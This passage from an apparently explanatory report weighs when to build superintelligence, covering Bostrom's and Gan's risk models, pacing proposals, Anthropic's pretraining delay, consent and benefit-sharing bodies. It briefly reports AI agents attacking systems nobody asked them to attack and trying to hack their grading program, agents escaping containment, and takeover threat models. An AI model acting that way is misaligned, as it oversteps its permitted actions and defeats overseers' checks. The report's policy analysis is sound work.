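The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(*t*) keeps rising for as long as

*r*P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the extinction risk that another year of safety work removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the value of the extra year of ordinary life.

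Suppose the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Another year of work would remove about 2.1 percentage points of risk, while the right side comes to 1.9 points. Waiting is worthwhile, but only just, and it stops being worthwhile after eight months. Bostrom's formula gives these waits for other cases:

| Risk today | 2% of risk removed per year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
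|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are often short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The risk at launch can still be high after a short wait. In the 10% column, everyone who waits launches when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, whatever it was at the start. That is higher than the one-in-six risk of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

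These waits also depend on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the eight-month wait would become 11 years, and the risk at launch would be 6.4%. If it added one year, people should wait about 36 years, until the risk was below 0.5%.

The model also overstates the harm of waiting. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, but only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but deaths are concentrated in old age and most people alive today are not old. With the actual rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%.

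The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on a person's age. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year would gain from a launch at any risk below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, and so loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. The mathematician Olle Häggström raises a separate objection about whether anyone may impose the gamble on people who have not consented.

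### Impatience, caution and missing outcomes

Discounting usually favours a later launch. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value. The 97% limit falls to 44%, and the eight-month wait lengthens to 2.6 years. Discounting can instead favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

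Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom allows for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before. With the figure he takes from health economics, doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, so a person would refuse the coin toss. But 1,400 years is so much longer than 40 that this adjustment lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%.

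One technical objection is that Bostrom's main calculations assume no major progress against ageing without superintelligence. If there were a 10% chance that ordinary medicine would give people now alive the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would rise from 40 years to 176, and the 97% limit would fall to 87%. Bostrom considers such breakthroughs only as variations on the main model. He thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would live to see it.

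His models also treat death as the worst outcome, but a small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else for centuries, with no hope of escape. If every failed launch led to a life as bad as a successful one would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. That case is extreme, but it shows that counting only death and a very long good life as possible outcomes makes launching look more acceptable.

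The hardest problem is that nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk. At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait in the model is zero if safety work removes 2% of the risk each year and more than nine years if it removes 10%. The model shows what people would need to know to choose a date, but it can't determine the date.

### A short pause near the end

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they have AGI, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, several years at the pre-AGI pace, and finally very slow work on fundamental questions.

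With these phases, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years after AGI is ready but before it is fully deployed. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner so that the productive work can start. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, AGI would normally take five years, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Developers can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. Such tests are good at catching very risky systems but poor at separating moderate risks from higher ones. A system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a system with a 20% risk. Testing helps only if developers are willing to hold back a system that fails.

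The advice to go fast now and slow down later depends on that burst of progress. It also assumes that developers will recognise when to slow down and will still control the system then. An AI could become dangerous during internal testing, before anyone decides whether to deploy it. Competition would also be fiercest at that point, when the first company to launch could expect enormous profits.

### How a pause could backfire

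Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If governments paused too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A pause with an exemption for national security could shift work from civilian companies to armies. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring an explosive advance in AI. A temporary halt could also become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it.

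Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but the lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban could prevent development from continuing elsewhere, but it would be the hardest to lift. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

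Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also worries that development could stop and then resume in a worse position. He prefers pacing, which would let governments speed development up or slow it down as their ability to cope changes. But he says nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

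Gan tests whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month and a deadline for each advance in AI. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from overtaking the leading lab.

He separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from creating a more capable model, and it depends on the size of the advance. A pause stops only step hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the total risk because each dangerous model stays in use longer. In Gan's scenario, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety research would in that case raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

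The scenario starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. The ceiling on state hazard is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. That is not especially strict, but without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety work would have to halve it almost six times.

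At the rate Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab uses all its computing power for safety. The lab therefore needs at least 17 months of safety work and has 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the lab could not keep both promises under any plan.

Gan proposes that the lab spend a year using all its computing power for safety research before developing further. During that year its computing power quadruples, so it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. If safety research is 69% as productive as he assumes, the lab can only just keep both promises.

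| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years | Lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None | None |
| One year of safety work, then all spare computing power for safety | 69% of that | 8% | 13% | All |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then a mix of safety and customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

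The plan would cut the risk from 75% to 8% while giving up only 13% of five years' services, but the two-year column shows why it would be hard to carry out. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, so hospitals would lose the AI tools they already use and the company would lose its income from them. The five-year loss is small only because services become far more valuable once development is complete. A government would probably have to pay for such a plan or force every competitor to follow it.

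Most of the important inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the 12 months of acceptable delay and an estimate that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40%. Gan treated those rules as a year-long pause and used the 40% figure to work out how productive safety research is. He chose other inputs for illustration, including the share of computing power that labs use for research. He notes that other risk estimates are lower, including one group of forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A lower starting risk doesn't change his limits on productivity, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

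Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause works best at the start, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. It cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later is better only if more capable models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month nine. Evidence on how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next would help decide between the two views.

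The model also assumes that labs obey the rules and that regulators can measure the danger, but neither is true today. Safety research can be hard to distinguish from capability research, because work that makes an AI follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

### Pacing proposals and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the improvement of AI models without stopping it. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

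Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to help build better AI faster, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that those countries' governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

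*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of progress. One suggestion is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company can use a much stronger model to build its successors.

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays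 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

Six weeks without pretraining does not mean six weeks without progress, because researchers can go on testing ideas and improving existing models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks that is slightly too low. The group has estimated the effect of other measures too:

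| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year |

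Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the estimate assumes the wait stays in place as AI advances. The cap comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose moving computing power to customers and safety research, with auditors checking how companies use it. They think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to negotiate something more lasting.

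Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and Anthropic's decision postponed it by two and a half days. About 425,000 people would die in that time, or one in every 19,000 people alive. By Bostrom's reasoning, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 19,000. Six weeks of extra safety work could plausibly do that, though nobody can measure such a small change.

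Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

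Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own speed. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first proposal, so a slowdown agreed among companies could benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason to give outside evaluators and governments the power to enforce the rules, a step Amodei also supports.

### If rivals will build it anyway

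The most common argument against slowing down is that others will keep going. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Amodei rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

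Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if a careful company builds superintelligence, and 60% of the time if a careless one does. Withdrawing looks like a bad bet if the careful company would otherwise win the race, but staying in doesn't guarantee that. If it is one of three equal competitors, its presence raises the overall chance that things go well from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points whichever company wins, the world would be better off if it withdrew.

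The rivalry argument also weakens the argument from benefits. If a competitor would build the same AI six months later, a company that stops delays the benefits by at most six months. It can't fairly claim both that stopping would deprive the world of a cure for cancer and that its rivals will build the AI that finds the cure anyway. It could still argue that a rival would share the benefits less widely or use the technology to oppress people. That is a serious concern about authoritarian states, but a weaker one about another American company.

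How much slowing down would help China is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

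Much of the disagreement is over how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States could use most of its lead over China to slow down, and this might succeed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

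An agreement could begin with a temporary pause rather than a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. Smaller or hidden projects would be harder to find, so the agreement would work best if dangerous AI still needed enormous computing power.

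## Future generations and consent

Bostrom's calculations of when to launch superintelligence count only people who are alive now, and they don't settle who may decide to take the risk. Premise 4 depends heavily on both points, because a risk that seems worth taking for people alive today can seem reckless once their descendants are counted or the people at risk have a say.

### Two ways of counting people

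On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of existing people counts, while on an impersonal view, the welfare of people who might come to exist also counts.

Suppose 8 billion people each have 40 years left to live. They could launch superintelligence now, with a 10% risk of extinction, and each gain 20 years if it went well. Or they could leave the launch to people living a century from now, when the risk will have fallen to 1% but everyone alive today will be dead. In either case, if humanity survives the launch, another 100 billion people will live for 80 years each.

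| | Launch now | Wait a century |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 10% | 1% |
| Average years left for each living person | 54 | 40 |
| Total years for living people | 432 billion | 320 billion |
| Total years, with future people included | 7,632 billion | 8,240 billion |

The person-affecting view favours launching now, while the impersonal view favours waiting. The verdict shifts from launching to waiting if more than about 16 billion people will be born in the future, roughly the number born in 120 years at the present rate. With 100 billion future people, it shifts even if each of their lives counts for only a sixth as much as a present one. A person can therefore prefer to wait without caring about the very distant future or valuing future people as much as living ones.

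### Astronomical waste

Bostrom himself made the best-known impersonal argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starting from how many people the universe could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

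He next assumes that these lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably give its members decent lives. He also assumes that a life counts equally no matter when it is lived or how many other people exist. If these assumptions hold, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than building advanced AI as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny part of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". If the usable future lasts at least a billion years, 1% of it is at least 10 million years.

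On the person-affecting view, Anthropic's delay of about two and a half days was worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 19,000. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a cut of one in 150 billion would be enough.

The 10-million-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that timing does not matter. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, the whole future is worth only about 100 present years, and a one-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about one year. Counting a child's pain less because it happens in 2200 is hard to justify. However, a 1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity would have the same effect on the sum, and that reason for discounting is harder to dismiss.

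Many people also reject the argument because it makes everyone now alive almost irrelevant. Eight billion people are less than a ten-trillionth of the number the supercluster could hold at once.

Even a strict impersonal view gives little support to a permanent ban on advanced AI, though it gives much more to a long wait until AI is safe. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that humanity is unlikely to settle other stars or protect itself from natural disasters without advanced AI. If so, never building it would waste most of the future too.

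### Whether faster progress makes the world safer

Delaying superintelligence for a long time is a good idea only if waiting is safe. Nuclear weapons already exist, and engineered viruses could cause a terrible pandemic whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress often lowers total risk for this reason.

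In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. Suppose the world has to pass through 100 dangerous years, with a hazard of 0.2% a year, before better technology makes it safe. The total risk is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the risk would be about 10%. If technology never made the world safe, a catastrophe would eventually happen at any speed of progress, so slowing down would not help humanity survive in the long run.

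Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As in Jones's model, people value extra consumption less as they get richer, but they value their lives just as much. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as societies get richer. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

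This argument works well for dangers that already exist but much less well for the danger of creating something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while never doing them removes it. Much of the danger from superintelligence is of this kind, which Gan calls step hazard. Delay reduces this danger only if researchers use the time to make the system safer.

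The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safeguards improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. AI could follow that pattern if its abilities improved faster than alignment methods.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* replies that AI will eventually drive nearly all growth, so stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but it is less convincing against a pause of a few years, during which existing AI and ordinary research would continue.

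Whether the need for protection from other dangers is a reason to hurry depends on how large those dangers are. If they carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and advanced AI would remove it at once, a ten-year delay would add roughly one percentage point of risk, but it would still make humanity safer if it cut the risk from AI by more than that. Protection from natural disasters is hardly a reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year.

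### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's 2026 paper for leaving out future people. He finds this strange from a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to make others care about them. He also suspects that this omission gives Bostrom an excuse, because Bostrom can attribute a reckless conclusion to the person-affecting view rather than to himself.

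The change is less sudden than it looks, because *Astronomical Waste* already said that anyone taking a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom had also planned to cover the impersonal view in the new paper, but he postponed that to limit the paper's length and said he might never write that part.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse an offer of life to the age of 1,000 if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He gives no survey to support this, and sick people do accept large risks from surgery. But he is right that people care about more than the length of their own lives. Many want grandchildren, or want humanity to continue after them. Häggström considers it paternalistic to override such wishes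 for people's own good.

He is angriest about consent. Bostrom's paper does not mention it, which Häggström calls a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Bostrom answered similar objections from other readers in an online discussion. He argued only that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible view, not that it is correct. He added that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. He agreed that people want their children to have happy lives, which favours a later launch, but noted that they may want the same for their parents, which favours an earlier one. He said that accounting for people's wish for the world not to end would require the analysis he had put off.

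On consent, Bostrom points out that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the trade-offs first. He also expects the actual decision about superintelligence to come from a far from ideal process, so he is more interested in how people might improve the outcome.

These are good defences of the paper as a partial analysis, but they also show why nobody should choose a policy based on it alone. The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, while superintelligence would be a single operation on 8 billion people, many of them young and healthy.

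The person-affecting view also has an uncomfortable consequence when applied to the past. If people in 1900 could have doubled their remaining years of life by accepting a 50% risk of extinction, the gamble would have been neutral when counting only their own expected years. But it would also have carried a 50% chance that nobody alive today would ever have existed.

### What consent could mean

Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be "tantamount to a blanket prohibition". A single refusal would stop the project. Societies do not require unanimity for smaller risks. For example, an ambulance may speed to hospital even though the pedestrians it passes never agreed to the danger. But the danger to each pedestrian is tiny, and no patient's need would justify driving through a crowd.

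Häggström asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be far more legitimate than a decision by a few company heads, but no existing institution could hold such a vote. Young children and future generations could not take part. A majority could also risk the lives of a large minority who voted no. And consent has to be informed, which is difficult when experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk.

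Elected governments already make decisions about war and nuclear weapons without a referendum, so they may be the most practical choice. But the American government answers to only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argued that governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. Much of the benefit would go to other countries and later generations, who have no vote in the next election.

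People who would die without faster medicine have a claim too. Someone with motor neurone disease who might live to see an AI-designed treatment has not consented to a pause. A government that forbids research is more like someone who stops a surgeon from operating than like a scientist who retires, so a pause could harm such patients and not merely fail to help them.

Still, needing treatment does not usually entitle a patient to put unwilling people in danger. A hospital may not take a kidney from someone who refuses, even to save a life. Sick people's claim to treatment is therefore a strong reason to keep any pause as short as safety allows and to spend more on medical research with existing AI during the pause, but a much weaker reason to risk everyone's lives without asking them.

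### What opinion polls can show

Opinion polls are the closest substitute for a world vote, but answers to general questions about AI show little about how much risk people would accept. Someone might think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or children's use of chatbots, and a person can fear extinction while hoping for a cancer cure. To test Häggström's prediction, a pollster would have to ask people in many countries whether they would accept a specific risk in exchange for a specific benefit, such as a 1% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

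### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the risk is so high that no informed person would accept it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers do not choose an AI's goals directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but the resulting goals may differ from the intended ones. Similarly, evolution shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception.

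A superintelligence with slightly strange goals would still have uses for the Earth's energy and materials, and people would be unable to stop it. Developers could not learn from their first serious mistake, because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence, with close monitoring of advanced chips and a willingness to use force against violators.

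In Bostrom's simplest model, launching advanced AI with a 99% risk of extinction would cut the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 14, so it would be a bad choice even for someone who cared only about living longer. To make up for the risk, success would have to give people more than 4,000 years of life on average. Cheap energy and clean water would make no noticeable difference to this result.

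Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die of something. This is true of individuals but not of humanity, which has outlived every earlier generation. The reply is therefore much weaker on an impersonal view.

The main disagreement is about the probability of extinction. The size of the benefits matters a great deal if the risk is 5%, but barely matters if it is 99%. Recent cases of AI agents escaping containment support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. They are weaker evidence for near-certain extinction, because people noticed those failures and survived them. But people might not be able to notice or survive a similar failure in a much more capable system.

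### The precautionary principle

Governments may have to act before anyone settles this disagreement. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against a serious or irreversible threat. The principle became prominent in environmental law. During climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

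Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it can require governments to control them. Druzin and colleagues would also require developers to show that their products are safe before selling them.

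The moral argument for precaution is stronger than the legal one. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. The European Court of Human Rights has often asked for evidence of a "real and immediate risk" to life, which would be hard to provide for a system that nobody has built. States could use the principle to defend strict AI rules, but a court probably would not force them to adopt any.

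John McGinnis takes the opposite view in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risks are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which research was dangerous. He also argues that national rules could give rogue states an advantage, and that international rules would fail because nobody could verify compliance. He would rather governments subsidised AI that poses no existential threat, so that people learn more about the dangers.

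The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's broader criticism is that strict precaution can rule out every option, because regulation has its own dangers. For example, a pause in AI could lead to deaths by delaying medicines. But Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and accepts a large margin of safety against them. Extinction fits that exception better than a delay in medicine does, because humanity can end a delay whenever it chooses, even though the deaths during it are irreversible.

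McGinnis's claim that the danger is not imminent has become hard to defend. He made it months before the release of ChatGPT, and Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. McGinnis's objection about verification is still serious. Inspectors could find the largest data centres, but they would need permission to enter them, including in countries that distrust one another.

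## An international body to share the benefits

Countries that distrust one another might still let inspectors into their data centres in return for a share of what AI produces. Benefit sharing covers any arrangement that gives part of AI's gains to countries or people outside the leading AI developers. It could help to make premise 5 true, because nothing about the technology ensures that its gains reach people widely. It could also give countries a reason to accept limits on dangerous systems. These aims can conflict, because the countries that most need the benefits may not be the ones that could do the most damage by refusing the limits.

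### Money, computing power, access and finished technologies

| What to share | Who gives it up | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Owners of AI companies, who keep less profit | Corrupt officials could steal it |
| Computing power | Other buyers of scarce chips | Recipients could train dangerous models |
| Access to models | Developers, who earn less from each user | Criminals or armies could misuse the models |
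| Finished technologies | Donors and patent holders | Recipients could depend on foreign parts and repairs |

Money is the easiest benefit to divide. It can pay for clinics, pipes or cash grants, but it gives recipients no say in how AI develops.

Computing power is expensive to share. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion with its chips, so even a 100-megawatt site would cost about $5 billion. It would also need reliable electricity, which many poor countries lack. Shared chips could also be misused, because the same chips that run a hospital's software could train a model that designs viruses.

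Access to an existing model costs much less, because each additional user adds only the cost of answering their questions. Developers can provide it through an application programming interface (API), which lets people use a model online without getting a copy. Developers can then block anyone who misuses the model, but they or their government could also cut off a whole country.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives users more independence, but nobody can take a published model back. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that open release also shares profits, because people can earn money with the model without paying its developer. The paper says this effect will probably be limited, since most outsiders lack the computing power and money to compete with large labs.

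Finished technologies are usually the safest thing to share, since a desalination plant, unlike AI chips, can't be used to create malware. Desalinating enough water for the 2.1 billion people without a safe supply would cost about $38 billion a year, not including delivery. A government that mainly wants healthier citizens should probably ask for vaccines and water plants before chips, but governments that want to be independent of the United States and China will ask for chips anyway.

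### Who would pay, vote and receive

| Design | Who pays | Who votes | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Member governments | Members, equally or by contribution | Members |
| Inspection agency | Member governments, mainly rich ones | Members, with a permanent place for the most advanced | Poorer members |
| Shared company | Investors | Shareholders, by size of stake | Shareholders and customers |
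| Windfall clause | Extremely profitable AI companies | Trustees of a fund | Whoever the trustees choose |

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries run machines that few of them could afford alone. A "CERN for AI" would let countries share a giant computing cluster in the same way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that such an institution could license organisations in different countries to offer access to its model or adapt the model for particular uses. Bringing much of the most advanced work into one institution might also make that work easier to secure.

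The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. The plan fails if a capable country stays out, because that country's companies could keep developing advanced AI after everyone else had stopped. It would also create the single controlling lab that Altman calls unacceptable.

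French President Emmanuel Macron wants a joint project for a different reason. According to iNews24's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026), he told the United Nations (UN) General Assembly in September that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build a leading open-source model. The project would make them less dependent on the United States and China, but it would add a competitor to the AI race instead of ending it.

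Either kind of laboratory would need far more money than CERN, which spends about $1.6 billion a year. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, more than 70 times as much per year as CERN spends.

The closest precedent may be ITER, the fusion project in France, because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. When its seven members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to build the machine for about €5 billion and produce a first plasma in 2016. The project is now expected to cost more than €20 billion, begin research in 2034 and start deuterium-tritium fusion in 2039.

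Part of the delay comes from how the members divide the work. Each member wanted its own factories to gain experience, so the members make most of the parts at home and ship them to France. Sections of the vacuum vessel arrived with edges that did not line up well enough to weld, and engineers had to repair them. Decisions can also be slow because many issues require unanimity, even though the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.

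Rival countries have kept working together on ITER, the international fusion project, through wars and sanctions. Each member can use the resulting know-how, though most pay only about 9% of the cost. But an AI laboratory that fell 18 years behind schedule, as ITER has, would have little to share if private companies had kept developing AI. It could succeed only if its members had stopped everyone else from doing so, and then its slowness might make it safer.

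### Help in exchange for inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. It also helps its poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. An equivalent for AI would inspect data centres and help countries use AI well if they follow safety rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the part of such a body that would share AI's benefits, a "Frontier AI Collaborative". It would acquire or develop AI systems for people whom private companies serve poorly, and work with local businesses and governments to put them into use. More speculatively, it could offer access to safe, powerful AI to reward countries that tighten their regulations or restrict military AI.

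The model for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

The payment has been small. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund aims to raise a little under €100 million a year in voluntary contributions, and the programme helps about 150 countries. That is less than €700,000 per country, and a single modern radiotherapy machine can cost more. The help isn't strictly a reward, since Pakistan receives it despite having nuclear weapons and never having signed the treaty. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan probably did far more than sums like these to persuade them to do without the bomb.

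Even so, the bargain has held better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now.

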